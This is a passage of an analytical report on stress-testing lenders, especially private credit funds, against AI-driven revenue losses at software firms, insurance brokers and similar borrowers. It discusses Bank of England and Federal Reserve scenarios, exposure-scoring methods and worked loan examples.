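In the Bank's scenario, investors expect AI to disrupt software and services companies, above all those with what the Bank calls a "smaller moat", so they mark down the value of those companies. Meanwhile, expensive energy and scarce hardware raise the cost of using AI and slow the arrival of new models. In the third year, the gains from AI are still coming more slowly than people had hoped, which holds back the recovery in technology and services.

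These two parts are consistent, since investors can fear a technology even when it is delayed. But in the resulting scenario, software firms lose value because of what AI might do later and lose revenue mostly because of a recession. The scenario does not cover AI tools taking customers quickly while the rest of the economy grows. Events since June also cast some doubt on the link between energy and AI. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England reported that energy prices had risen since July while frontier AI capabilities had kept growing.

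The recovery at the end, though weak, makes it sensible for a lender to give a struggling firm more time. Shares in the worst-hit sectors fall by 50% and are still about 35% below their starting level in the last year. If the example firm's value moves in the same way, which is roughly right if the listed companies have little debt, it drops from $100 million to $50 million, which just covers the $45 million loan, and then climbs back to $65 million. A lender that extends the loan gets its money back. If the firm were obsolete, it would be worth about $20 million by the third year, and the extension would have left the lender worse off. The Bank of England wants to learn how firms in trouble use such extensions, including extensions of loans and of the funds that hold them. Extensions could work well in the exercise, but that result would not carry over to borrowers whose customers have gone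 for good.

The Bank designed the exercise to find out whether British companies would lose access to finance in a deep downturn, and a downturn that hits every sector is the right tool for that. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, presented the scenario as worse than the financial crisis, and the private credit lobby, in AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), called it "deliberately very severe". The Bank's own comparison is more mixed. Share and loan prices fall further than in past crises, but UK GDP falls by less than it did in 2008–09 and recovers more slowly. The scenario is almost certainly a tougher test than a collapse of software alone for a lender with loans in many industries, but it may well be a milder one for a fund that lends only to software firms.

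### First findings, and what may come next

The Bank collected data from the participants before it wrote the scenario, and published the main results in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The data come from 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds, who account for about half of recent private credit activity in Britain and a third of private equity buyouts. These managers have money in more than 520 UK companies, with combined revenue of over £230 billion and EBITDA of around £40 billion. If these companies all lost 20% of their revenue, they would lose about £46 billion, more than their entire EBITDA. How many could still pay interest would depend almost entirely on how far they cut their costs.

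The median British borrower has net debt of about six times EBITDA, compared with 4.5 times for the example firm used so far, so it has less room for its earnings to fall. However, only about 5% of the private credit debt matures by the end of 2027. Half matures by 2030, when the scenario ends, so a five-year test can catch refinancing problems that a two-year test would miss.

The Bank of England also found that around half of the funds borrow little or nothing against their assets, and that just under a quarter of UK private credit is in funds whose investors can periodically ask for their money back. These findings describe the starting position, and the first round is meant to show how participants behave under stress. The Bank planned to publish interim findings from the round before the end of 2026 and a final report in the first half of 2027. By late October the round was in its final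 stages, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

The same report has the only public news about the next SWES. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that turmoil caused by AI was among the options, another that the Bank had decided nothing yet, and a third that there were options other than AI. An AI exercise need not cover borrowers that AI makes obsolete. The worries Claims Journal lists are a bubble in AI share prices, cyberattacks, and trading agents that all react to a shock in the same way.

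These exercises are also slow. The Bank launched the current one in December 2025 and will take about a year and a half to finish it. Andrew Bailey, its governor, explained in a *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that the Bank had to consider the firms' constraints and keep their costs down. If the next SWES took as long and started in mid-2027, its results would arrive around the end of 2028, when many of the software loans will be falling due.

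### The Federal Reserve's scenario

The Federal Reserve's stress test of large US banks has more direct consequences because it affects their capital requirements, but its scenarios are less relevant to sectoral obsolescence. Each scenario consists of 28 variables, such as GDP, unemployment, share prices and interest rates, according to regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for '26* (2026). None of these variables tracks the revenue of an individual industry.

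The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) assumes that unemployment rises to 10% while GDP falls by 4.6%, share prices by 58% and commercial property prices by 39%. The 2025 scenario had a deeper fall in GDP, 7.8%, but milder falls in share and commercial property prices. In both years the short-term interest rate drops to almost zero, whereas it rises in the Bank of England's scenario.

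The table sets the two official scenarios beside an invented one for fast AI progress. The numbers in the last column are only illustrations.

| | Bank of England SWES | Federal Reserve 2026 | Fast AI progress (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trade breakdown, energy prices | Severe recession | AI tools replace subscription software |
| GDP | −4% | −4.6% | Grows 3% a year |
| Unemployment | 7.5% | 10% | Up one point |
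| Short-term interest rate | Up to 7% | Down to 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Share prices overall | −35% | −58% | +10% |
| Exposed software revenue | −20% by year 2 (all technology) | Not specified | −20% by year 2, −40% by year 5 |
| Afterwards | Slow recovery | Recovery | No recovery |

Large banks would probably get through the scenario in the last column. *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that in the 2026 test, 32 banks absorbed nearly $708 billion of projected losses, and their combined ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. The largest banks had committed $123 billion to private credit funds and BDCs. Losing all of it, which is hardly conceivable, would have added up to about a sixth of those projected losses. The true commitments are probably higher, but they would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.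 That conclusion does not extend to the funds themselves, which the Federal Reserve does not test.

The Federal Reserve could add a sector story to its scenario, but its rules are moving towards predictability. *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describes a proposal to narrow the range of values for some variables. The Federal Reserve also asked the public to comment on the 2026 scenarios before using them, and *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports five responses. Banks have a reasonable case for predictability, because a surprising scenario can change how much capital they need from one year to the next. But predictability leaves little room for an unfamiliar shock, which fits better in an exploratory exercise that sets no capital requirements.

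### A template from climate tests

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has already tested financial firms against a technology that damages particular industries. *An energy transition risk stress test for the financial system of the Netherlands* (Vermeulen et al., 2018) estimates what a sudden move away from fossil fuels would do to Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds over five years. In its technology shock, a breakthrough doubles the share of renewable energy, and equipment that depends on fossil fuels loses its value. The other scenarios are a policy shock that raises the carbon price by $100 a tonne, a combination of the two shocks, and a loss of confidence in which households and firms put off spending.

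The economists began with an ordinary model of the world economy, which gave them paths for GDP, interest rates and the stock market as a whole. To spread the shock across industries, they calculated a "transition vulnerability factor" for each of 56 industries from the carbon dioxide emitted in making its final products, including its suppliers' emissions. They scaled the factors so that the average across the economy was 1. If the market falls by 10% and an industry has a factor of 3, its shares fall by 30%. The factors changed with the scenario, because a carbon price and a cheap rival technology hurt different industries. In the confidence shock, every industry had a factor of 1.

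Finally, the economists applied these falls, and matching changes in credit risk, to what the institutions owned. The largest losses across the scenarios were 3% of the tested assets for banks, 10% for pension funds and 11% for insurers. The banks' main capital ratio could drop by about four percentage points. Vermeulen and colleagues judged the losses sizeable but manageable.

Much of this would work for AI. A supervisor needs an economy-wide path, a factor for each industry and a list of what each lender holds, and can improve each separately. An AI test could also trace job cuts among customers, much as this method traces emissions through suppliers. Many software firms charge per user, so they lose revenue when their customers cut staff, even if no customer leaves. A good AI factor would therefore account for who an industry's customers are.

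The multiplication does not carry over. It works when the whole market falls. If AI raises the market by 10% and software has a factor of 3, the formula gives software shares a 30% gain, when the point of the scenario is that software loses. A negative factor would fix the sign, but would still give no loss in a year when the market was flat. It is better to add a separate shock for each industry to the market's return:

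Industry return = market return + industry shock

With a market return of +10% and a software shock of −60 percentage points, software shares fall by 50%. If software were a tenth of the market, the rest of the market would need to rise by almost 17% for the whole market to gain 10%. The writer then has to say which companies account for that rise, and whether the lenders in the test own shares in any of them.

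Exposure to AI also has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Emissions are a physical quantity that changes slowly and that statistical offices already record, whereas exposure to AI is an estimate that can change when a new model comes out. Industry averages would hide the difference in exposure between the marketing tool and the hospital billing system, so software would need factors for individual products or borrowers.

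### Success and disappointment

Lenders could lose a great deal of money if AI disappoints, as well as if it succeeds. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to more than double this year to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies. If customers then paid less for AI than the builders had planned, some of this debt would be hard to repay. Hyperscalers could draw on their other businesses, but a company that borrowed to build a single data centre for a single tenant has no other business to draw on.

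These two shocks result from opposite news, so an investor who owns both software and AI shares may offset at least part of the loss on one with a gain on the other. A lender cannot do the same, because a borrower that does very well still repays only what it owes.

Suppose a fund has lent $50 million to software firms and $50 million to data centres, and each shock destroys 30% of the loans it hits. If AI succeeds, the fund loses $15 million on software and earns nothing extra on data centres. If AI disappoints, it loses $15 million on data centres. A fund with all $100 million in software would lose $30 million if AI succeeds and nothing if it disappoints. Splitting the loans halves the worst loss but means the fund loses money in both cases.

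Software firms and AI companies that have borrowed could also fail together. This could happen if AI tools become very good, and also very cheap because many companies offer similar ones. Software firms would lose their customers, while AI companies would earn too little to pay for their data centres. The two groups are already linked, more mildly, through interest rates. The Bank of England noted in November that AI investment adds to the demand for capital and may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would raise interest payments for software firms with floating-rate loans. AI investment could also disappoint first, and the damage could last if lenders that had lost money on data centres refused to refinance any technology company.

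Both shocks may hit the same institutions. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI-related assets but could suffer through their strong links with nonbanks. Banks' exposure to software loans also comes largely through nonbanks. A supervisor should therefore run both shocks on the same set of lenders, then run a third scenario that combines them. Adding up the results of two separate exercises with different participants would not show which lenders lose from both shocks.

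### Stress tests have missed crises before

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), by Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the BIS, argued that system-wide stress tests had failed to reveal the weaknesses that led to the crisis of 2007–09. It gave two reasons. In a boom, asset prices are high and defaults are low, so the models start from favourable numbers and the scenarios tend to be too mild. The models also leave out most of the ways in which lenders make each other's losses worse. The paper concluded that such tests give poor early warning in calm times and may even do harm by reassuring people.

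Software lending in 2025 fits this description uncomfortably well, with very few missed payments and spreads no higher than for other borrowers.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledged that stress tests can be effective once a crisis has started. The best-known case is the 2009 US test, which found that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Investors then had an estimate of the shortfall instead of a general fear. It is less clear that this would work for private credit, because no supervisor can order a fund's investors to put in more money.

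Another reply is that a stress test can be useful without detecting a new risk. The BIS, the Bank of England and many investors have already noticed that AI could hurt software borrowers. The open questions are how large the losses would be and how lenders would respond, and a test can help answer them even if nobody can say how likely the scenario is. The second round of the SWES also directly addresses the complaint about missing feedback.

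The warning about false comfort is harder to answer. Suppose the Bank of England reports in 2027 that private markets coped with its scenario. Many readers would be reassured about the risk AI poses to software loans, although the participating firms had modelled a recession in which AI progress slowed down. The Bank could prevent this misunderstanding with little extra work by asking the firms, in the second round, to retest their software loans on the assumption that borrowers' revenue never recovers.

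## How to estimate which borrowers lose revenue, and how fast

The supervisor has to divide a sector's loss among individual borrowers and decide how quickly each one loses revenue. If a scenario cuts software revenue by 20%, for example, a lender still needs to know how much of the loss falls on the maker of a marketing copywriting tool and how much on a hospital billing firm.

### Four ways to lose revenue

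Many software firms charge by the seat, which is a paid account for one user. For such a firm,

Revenue = customers × seats per customer × price per seat

AI can reduce a firm's number of customers, the seats each customer buys and the price per seat, and these reductions multiply. A firm that loses 10% of its customers, 10% of the seats at its remaining customers and 10% of its price loses about 27% of its revenue. Firms that stand between buyers and sellers, such as insurance brokers, also face the risk that AI agents will do the searching and bypass them.

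Customers leave when they can get the same functions for less, and AI increasingly lets them build those functions themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs of buying software and of building it. A customer that buys pays for the subscription, for connecting and administering the product, and for being locked in. A customer that builds pays to write, check, host and maintain the software and to move its data across, and also bears the expected cost of failures. AI has mainly cut the cost of writing the software.

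Cheaper coding affects some products more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the copywriting tool and the billing system each cost a customer $200,000 over three years, and that the cost of writing a replacement for either has fallen from $150,000 to $30,000. The other costs of replacing the copywriting tool come to $110,000, so the total falls from $260,000 to $140,000 and building becomes cheaper than buying. For the billing system, the other costs come to $300,000, because checking and maintenance are expensive and a failure could cost the hospital millions. Building then costs $330,000, so the hospital keeps its subscription.

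The evidence on whether customers are building software instead of buying it is mixed. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Yet purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms build for themselves fell. The national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not show an increase if the same staff built more. Skipped purchases also reduce a vendor's new sales before they reduce its existing subscriptions, so both findings could be right.

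Contract length determines when an existing customer can leave. Suppose half of a vendor's customers decide to leave. If they have three-year contracts that expire evenly over the next three years, the vendor loses about 17% of its original customers each year. If they have one-year contracts, it loses all 50% in the first year.

A customer may also stay but need fewer seats, because it has cut staff or because AI agents now do work that employees used to do in the product. Contracts often fix a minimum number of seats until renewal, which delays the loss. After renewal, the vendor can try to charge for something other than seats. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the published prices of 52 AI and cloud products in September and found that established products such as GitHub Copilot and Notion had added usage charges on top of the seat price. Charging for results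 was rare and confined to customer service. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves.

Usage charges can maintain a firm's revenue while its profit falls, because running AI models costs money. Suppose the software firm from the earlier sections, with $10 million of EBITDA, has $40 million of revenue. If it replaces $8 million of seat revenue with the same amount of AI usage revenue, and the cost of serving that revenue rises from 20% to 50% of it, total revenue stays the same but EBITDA falls by $2.4 million. A scenario that specifies only revenue would miss this decline.

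Cheaper programming also brings new competitors. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found up to 575, a third of them created since February 2025. Few have taken many customers. On Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, AppFlowy has 2.4% as many yearly installs as Notion, which it imitates. Bruno has 54% as many as Postman, the developer tool it competes with, but Bruno is older than ChatGPT. This autumn the open-source project Craft used AI agents to produce early versions of 12 applications in 12 days, including rivals to Photoshop and Excel. By the project's own estimate, the median application is 50% ready for real work.

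Large vendors can do as much damage by bundling. Microsoft's office subscriptions that include its AI assistant cost $18 to $32 per user a month, and customers who have one may not pay separately for a copywriting tool.

Data, certifications and connections to other systems make it harder for a new rival to win customers, but they help less against a price war, because customers who don't intend to leave can still mention the cheaper rival at renewal. Price cuts also reduce earnings more than other ways of losing the same revenue, because the vendor still has to serve every customer. If the example firm cuts its prices by 10%, its EBITDA falls by $4 million, or 40%. If it loses 10% of its customers instead, its EBITDA falls by $3.2 million, because it saves the cost of serving them.

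An intermediary can lose its customers even if its service remains useful. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received 207,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, but monthly questions have fallen by 99% since 2022. Users had no contract and nothing to transfer, so this is about as fast as customers can leave.

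Insurance brokers have more protection. They need licences and have agreements with insurers, and companies buying complicated cover want someone to negotiate it and help with claims. But most policies run for a year, so a client that no longer wants a broker can leave within twelve months. Brokers can lose simple car and home insurance most easily.

### Scores based on jobs, and on what companies write

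A supervisor with thousands of borrowers can't study each one and needs a score. The most common scores start from occupations. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a firm:

Firm exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × exposure of the occupation)

An occupation's exposure depends on how many of its tasks a language model can do. One widely used measure gives a task full weight if the model can do it directly and half weight if the model also needs other software. If programmers with a score of 0.8 earn 60% of a firm's payroll and sales staff with a score of 0.4 earn the rest, the firm's payroll-weighted score is 0.64. Two of the leading occupation measures have a correlation of 0.85 across 889 occupations, so the choice between them matters only moderately.

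The formula measures what a firm's employees do, but a lender needs to know what the firm's customers pay for. The copywriting firm and the billing firm both employ programmers and sales staff, so they would get nearly the same score. A high score may even be good news, because it means the firm could save a lot of labour. To estimate seat losses, it would be better to apply the formula to the borrower's customers. If a vendor sells mainly to call centres, the lender can use the exposure of call-centre workers to estimate how many seats might disappear.

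Another approach is to read companies' own disclosures. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had risk disclosures that were mostly substantive, meaning they described a specific mechanism and concrete controls. Most disclosures were closer to "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".

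The classifier is fairly good at finding mentions of risk. In a test on 474 passages that a person had checked, it found 97% of the mentions, and 82% of the passages it flagged were correct. It agreed much less with the human labels on the kind of risk. A supervisor could use such a tool to notice when companies in an industry start worrying, but not to rank borrowers by what they write. Listed companies write mostly for shareholders, and most private credit borrowers have no listed shares.

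The European Central Bank (ECB) has developed an indicator of companies' exposure to AI opportunities and risks for Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a special feature of its November *Financial Stability Review*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a sizeable share of companies are exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. The indicator combines opportunities and risks, which is reasonable for a general survey of the economy, but a lender needs them measured separately because it shares in a borrower's losses but not its gains.

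### Separating exposure from resilience

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, propose a scheme called AI-ER that separates the pressure on a business from its ability to respond. An assessor rates the business from 1 to 5 on nine questions. Exposure is

E = max(substitutability, replicability) + 1 if competition or customer pressure is 4 or more + M

Substitutability asks whether AI can deliver what the customer pays for, and replicability asks how easily somebody could copy the offering. M is +1 if AI weakens the business model, −1 if it strengthens it and 0 if neither is clear. The maximum is there because one serious threat is enough: a product may be hard to copy and still lose its customers to a different kind of AI tool. Resilience is

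R = min(protective position, adaptability) + 1 if AI maturity and implementation are both 4 or more − 1 if economic viability is 2 or less

The minimum applies here because a strong position does not make up for an inability to change. Both results stay between 1 and 5, and 4 or 5 counts as high.

The ratings below are illustrative guesses for three invented firms. The broker arranges insurance for mid-sized companies.

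| | Copywriting tool | Hospital billing software | Insurance broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Replicability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Competition | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Customer pressure | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Business model (M) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **5** | **3** | **4** |
| Protective position | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Adaptability | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI maturity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Implementation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
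| Economic viability | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Resilience** | **2** | **3** | **3** |

The ranking looks sensible, but the categories built on it are less convincing. In AI-ER, a firm with high exposure and low resilience is an "Acute Threat", so the broker and the copywriting tool fall in the same category. The billing firm has low exposure and low resilience ("Rebuilding Required"), but it too would be an Acute Threat if the assessor had rated its competition 4 instead of 3. Mandl and colleagues recommend marking scores of 3 as close to the threshold, and they say that nobody has yet tested the scheme against what later happened to companies. A stress test should use the scores to rank borrowers and ignore the categories.

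AI-ER has one feature that would suit private credit particularly well. It takes the median of several independent ratings and measures how far they agree:

Agreement = 1 − (sum of distances from the median) / (2 × number of ratings)

Large software borrowers often have several BDC lenders, and each has inside knowledge of the company. If three lenders rate a borrower's substitutability 2, 3 and 5, the median is 3 and the agreement score is 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. A supervisor could ask the lenders why they disagree. Lenders already collect information for such ratings. *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending* (Shperlik, 2026) reports that managers rely on low loan-to-value ratios, proprietary data and direct measures of cash flow.

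### How European banks have judged exposed borrowers

The best evidence on how lenders assess AI exposure comes from European banks. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), an ECB working paper, uses AnaCredit, the euro area's register of bank loans to firms, which covers exposures above €25,000. Each bank reports its own estimate of each borrower's one-year probability of default (PD). The sample has about 6.8 million observations, each for one firm, one bank and one quarter, and covers unlisted non-financial firms in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 through 2024.

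The economists measured each industry's exposure to AI with five indices, most of them built from occupations. They combined this with a measure of public attention to AI in each country and quarter, based on Google searches and Wikipedia page views. Attention was flat until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and then rose sharply. They tested whether banks changed their PDs more for borrowers in exposed industries as attention rose.

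If several banks assign different probabilities of default (PDs) to the same firm in the same quarter, the difference comes from the banks, because the firm is the same. The PDs one bank assigns to firms in the same country and narrow industry show how it ranks those competitors.

On average, banks thought AI was good for exposed borrowers. When attention rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized move, PDs for firms in the most exposed quarter of industries fell by about 5% (from 2% to 1.9%, for example) relative to other borrowers. The fall also appears when a bank keeps lending to the same firm, so it does not come from firms moving to more lenient banks. The fall was about 7% for firms that use relatively little labour and 3% for firms that use a lot. Buchetti and colleagues explain that where labour is central to what a firm sells, AI threatens the business as well as cutting its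 costs.

Banks that specialized in a borrower's industry, with at least 10% of their corporate lending there before ChatGPT, cut the probability of default (PD) they assigned to highly exposed firms by 11–16% more than other banks lending to the same firm. A long relationship with the borrower made no difference. The data do not show that the specialists' optimism was justified, because disagreement between them and other banks did not predict which side was right.

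Within exposed industries, market leaders lost some of their advantage over smaller rivals in banks' risk assessments. For the same rise in attention, the leader's PD rose by about 8% relative to that of the smallest firm in its market. Leaders still benefited from the general improvement, so banks did not consider them riskier than before.

Leaders also had 3.8% less drawn credit and 2.4% less committed credit, relative to the smallest competitor. The chance that one of a leader's lending relationships would end in a given quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 7.1%, and the chance that it would gain a new lender fell by 0.6 points, from 2.2%. These results don't show whether credit fell because banks were less willing to lend or because leaders wanted to borrow less.

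Repayment followed the same pattern. About 8.2% of firms fell into arrears or went more than 90 days overdue within the following year. Higher-ranked firms normally fall behind less often, but in highly exposed markets their advantage narrowed by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. This held even after the economists controlled for the average PD that banks had already assigned, so the market rankings contained information about risk that the PDs did not. Banks may have foreseen the trouble or reacted to its early signs.

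The economists stress that these results do not show that AI makes exposed borrowers safer. The sample ends in December 2024, two months before the first preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets AI agents write and test software over many steps. It covers bank borrowers of all kinds, while the loans at issue here are mostly to software firms that private equity owners have loaded with debt.

US banks seem more worried, but they answered a different question. In the Federal Reserve's January survey of loan officers, a majority of banks said they were less likely to lend to businesses that AI would hurt, and some were more likely to lend to those that would benefit, according to GlobeSt's *AI exposure emerges as factor in bank lending decisions* (2026). The European indices did not separate these two groups, so an industry where AI mostly cuts costs could have the same score as one where AI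 replaces the product.

In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon found that the households banks' scoring models rate safest are also the most exposed to losing income to AI, because steady, well-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. This is a reason for caution about relying on default probabilities. The analogy with software firms is loose, but they also borrowed on good terms because of steady income that AI may now threaten.

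### Why one number for a sector is not enough

The European results make it hard to justify applying the same shock to every firm in a market. If AI helps some of those firms and hurts others, the average change in revenue won't show which borrowers fail.

Suppose a sector consists of identical firms like the example, each with $40 million of revenue, $10 million of EBITDA and $4.5 million of interest. Each dollar of lost revenue reduces EBITDA by 50 cents, because the firm can cut some costs. If every firm loses 20% of its revenue, EBITDA falls to $6 million and all of them can still pay their interest. If half the firms lose 40% and the rest lose nothing, the sector loses the same total revenue, but EBITDA at the affected firms falls to $2 million and they can't pay their interest.

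Applying one average loss to the whole sector can also overstate the damage. If every firm loses 30% of its revenue, EBITDA falls to $4 million and the whole sector is in trouble. If half the firms lose 60% and the others lose nothing, only half the sector is in trouble. A single sector-wide figure therefore understates the damage from small shocks and overstates the damage from large ones.

It would be better for the supervisor to give lenders a sector average and a spread around it, and have them place their borrowers in the spread by score. If the average revenue loss is 20%, the most exposed third might lose 40%, the middle third 15% and the least exposed third 5%. To stop every lender from putting its own borrowers in the safest third, the supervisor should rank the borrowers itself or compare the scores that different lenders give the same borrower. Market leaders should not get a milder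 shock just because they lead. They should not get a harsher one either, because the European effect is too small to justify it and nobody knows whether it holds for software firms.

### What the fall in brokers' shares says about their loans

Share prices also show how investors rank firms, and they react within hours. On 9 February 2026, shares in US insurance brokers fell after Insurify, an online insurance agent, released an app that lets people compare insurance inside ChatGPT. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Willis Towers Watson fell 12%, its worst day since November 2008, while Arthur J. Gallagher fell 9.9% and Aon 9.3%. *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026), an essay published by the University of Wisconsin's business school, put the total loss at more than $20 billion and argued that investors had misjudged what brokers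 do.

The cause of the fall is less clear than the headlines suggest. News of the Insurify app came out on 3 February, six days before the fall, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026). Leader's Edge's *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026), a sponsored article, instead attributes the fall to a home insurance app from the Spanish insurer Tuio, which OpenAI approved the same day. Software shares had also been falling for weeks, so investors may have been looking for other vulnerable industries.

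The Insurify app is for car insurance, while the big brokers mostly serve companies. An analyst at CreditSights, a credit research firm, told S&P Global that the short-term effect on the major brokers should be "relatively limited". An index of European insurers' shares fell only 1.3%, according to Snape's *AI vs brokers*. But after the fall in the US, most brokers' shares had still not regained their earlier highs in late March.

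The falls also varied widely within a small industry. Over that week, up to Thursday's close, Gallagher's shares fell 17.9% and Brown & Brown's only 3.6%. Sector is also a poor guide over longer periods. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how each company's weekly share returns move with unexpected changes in AI use. Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, itself a software firm, has the strongest positive link, and Moderna, a vaccine maker, has the most negative.

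Share prices are hard for a lender to interpret because they combine the near and distant future, while the loan depends mostly on the near future. Suppose the example firm, worth $100 million with $45 million of debt, had listed shares that fell by 12%. Shareholders would lose $6.6 million, and the loan would still look well covered. Investors might expect the firm's cash to shrink by 0.7% a year forever, which gives about the same loss under the valuation formula used earlier. In that case, the firm would still earn almost $9.7 million a year after five years, and the lender could ignore the fall in share price.

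But investors might instead see a 12% chance that the firm becomes obsolete and is worth only $25 million, which would leave shareholders with nothing. The share price would fall by about the same amount. If the firm did become obsolete, the lender would lose $20 million of its $45 million loan, so its expected loss would be $2.4 million, or about 5% of the loan. An analyst can't tell these two cases apart from the share price alone. Prices of the firm's traded debt or of options on its shares would help, but most private credit borrowers have neither.

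Share prices can help supervisors decide which industries to test, and large differences between similar firms show where to look more closely. But share prices are a poor basis for a revenue path. A supervisor that translated a 12% fall in share prices into a 12% fall in revenue would have no reason to think the result was even roughly right.

### Slow, medium and fast paths

Survey data mostly point to slow change. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports an ECB study of about 6,000 firms, which found that about 70% of euro area firms used AI in some way in 2025 but only 7% described their use as significant. Eurostat's figure is much lower, at about 20% of EU enterprises, up 6.5 percentage points in a year. The two surveys sample different firms and define use differently, so the growth within one survey is more informative than the gap between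 them.

AI is improving faster than people are changing how they use it. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of software task that leading AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Customers could therefore change their buying decisions suddenly, though they would still have to check and maintain what the agents produce. According to the ECB feature, the share of task-related conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in which people handed over the work, instead of working with the AI, rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. If that trend continues among software firms' customers, those firms could lose per-seat subscriptions.

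The paths below apply the revenue formula with assumed yearly losses. They are not forecasts.

| Path (assumption) | Customers lost a year | Seats lost a year | Price cut a year | Revenue after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 1% | 1% | −4% | −8% | −18% |
| Medium | 4% | 3% | 3% | −10% | −18% | −40% |
| Fast | 10% | 7% | 7% | −22% | −39% | −71% |

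The medium path is close to the invented scenario in the previous section, where revenue was down 20% after two years and 40% after five. The fast path is a plausible bad case for a product like the copywriting tool. Stack Overflow, a free website, has lost about two thirds of its new questions a year since 2022, and paid software with contracts and stored data should decline more slowly.

The billing firm belongs on the slow path. The broker has no seats, but the supervisor can apply the same totals to lost clients and lower commissions, and the medium path seems a cautious choice. Borrowers whose lenders disagree about their exposure should go through two paths, because assigning borrowers to paths is the weakest part of the exercise. For a borrower with long contracts, the lender should delay the revenue losses until the contracts expire.

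Lenders can check these assumptions against net revenue retention, which many software firms already report to them. It is the revenue that last year's customers pay this year, as a percentage of what they paid last year, so it reflects cancellations, lost seats and price cuts. The paths assume 96%, 90% and 78%. If a borrower's figure is 105%, none of the paths has started. If it has dropped from 105% to 95% in a year, the lender should probably stop using the slow path.

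Even the slow path may hurt a lender that counted on growth. Suppose the lender sized a loan assuming the borrower's revenue would grow by 10% a year. If revenue shrinks by 4% a year instead, after five years it is about half of what the lender planned for.

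## From lost revenue to default and loss

To turn each borrower's projected revenue into a loss estimate, the supervisor has to work out when the borrower would run out of money, how much the lender would get back and how many borrowers would fail together. The answers depend heavily on how the lender made the loan.

### What secures a software loan

A bank that lends to a factory can sell the machines and land if the borrower defaults, but a software firm pledges its code, trademarks, customer contracts and usually its own shares, few of which are worth much to anyone not running the business. Private credit funds still lend to software firms against their cash flow. They usually cap the loan at a multiple of EBITDA and a share of enterprise value, and add covenants such as a ceiling on debt relative to EBITDA. Enterprise value is the weaker measure because nobody can observe the price a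 buyer would pay until the firm is sold.

For firms that have no EBITDA yet, lenders size the loan as a multiple of yearly subscription income. The borrower typically has to keep a minimum amount of cash for the first few years, and an earnings test replaces that requirement once the firm is expected to be profitable. Suppose a firm has $50 million of subscription revenue and $55 million of costs, and borrows $100 million at 10%. After interest, it has a cash shortfall of $15 million a year. If revenue grows by 25% a year for two years while costs rise to $60 million, EBITDA reaches $18 million and covers the interest 1.8 times. If revenue stops growing instead, the firm has to cut more than a quarter of its costs to pay its interest, so the loan can go bad even if no customers leave.

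Lenders have become more careful with small companies in general. Noto reports that the median new loan to a small borrower this year is 3.8 times EBITDA, down from 4.6 times for loans made in 2021 or earlier. Many of the older loans are still outstanding.

### One borrower, worked through

The borrower in this example owes six times its EBITDA, like the median British company in the Bank of England's data, while the software firm in the earlier examples owed 4.5 times. Its revenue is $100 million and its EBITDA is $35 million. It owes $210 million at 10%, so its yearly interest is $21 million and its interest coverage is 1.67. At 14 times EBITDA the firm is worth $490 million, so its loan-to-value is 43%.

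Revenue then falls by 20%. Of the firm's $65 million of costs, $39 million is fixed and $26 million shrinks as customers leave. If the firm loses the revenue by cutting prices instead, its costs stay the same.
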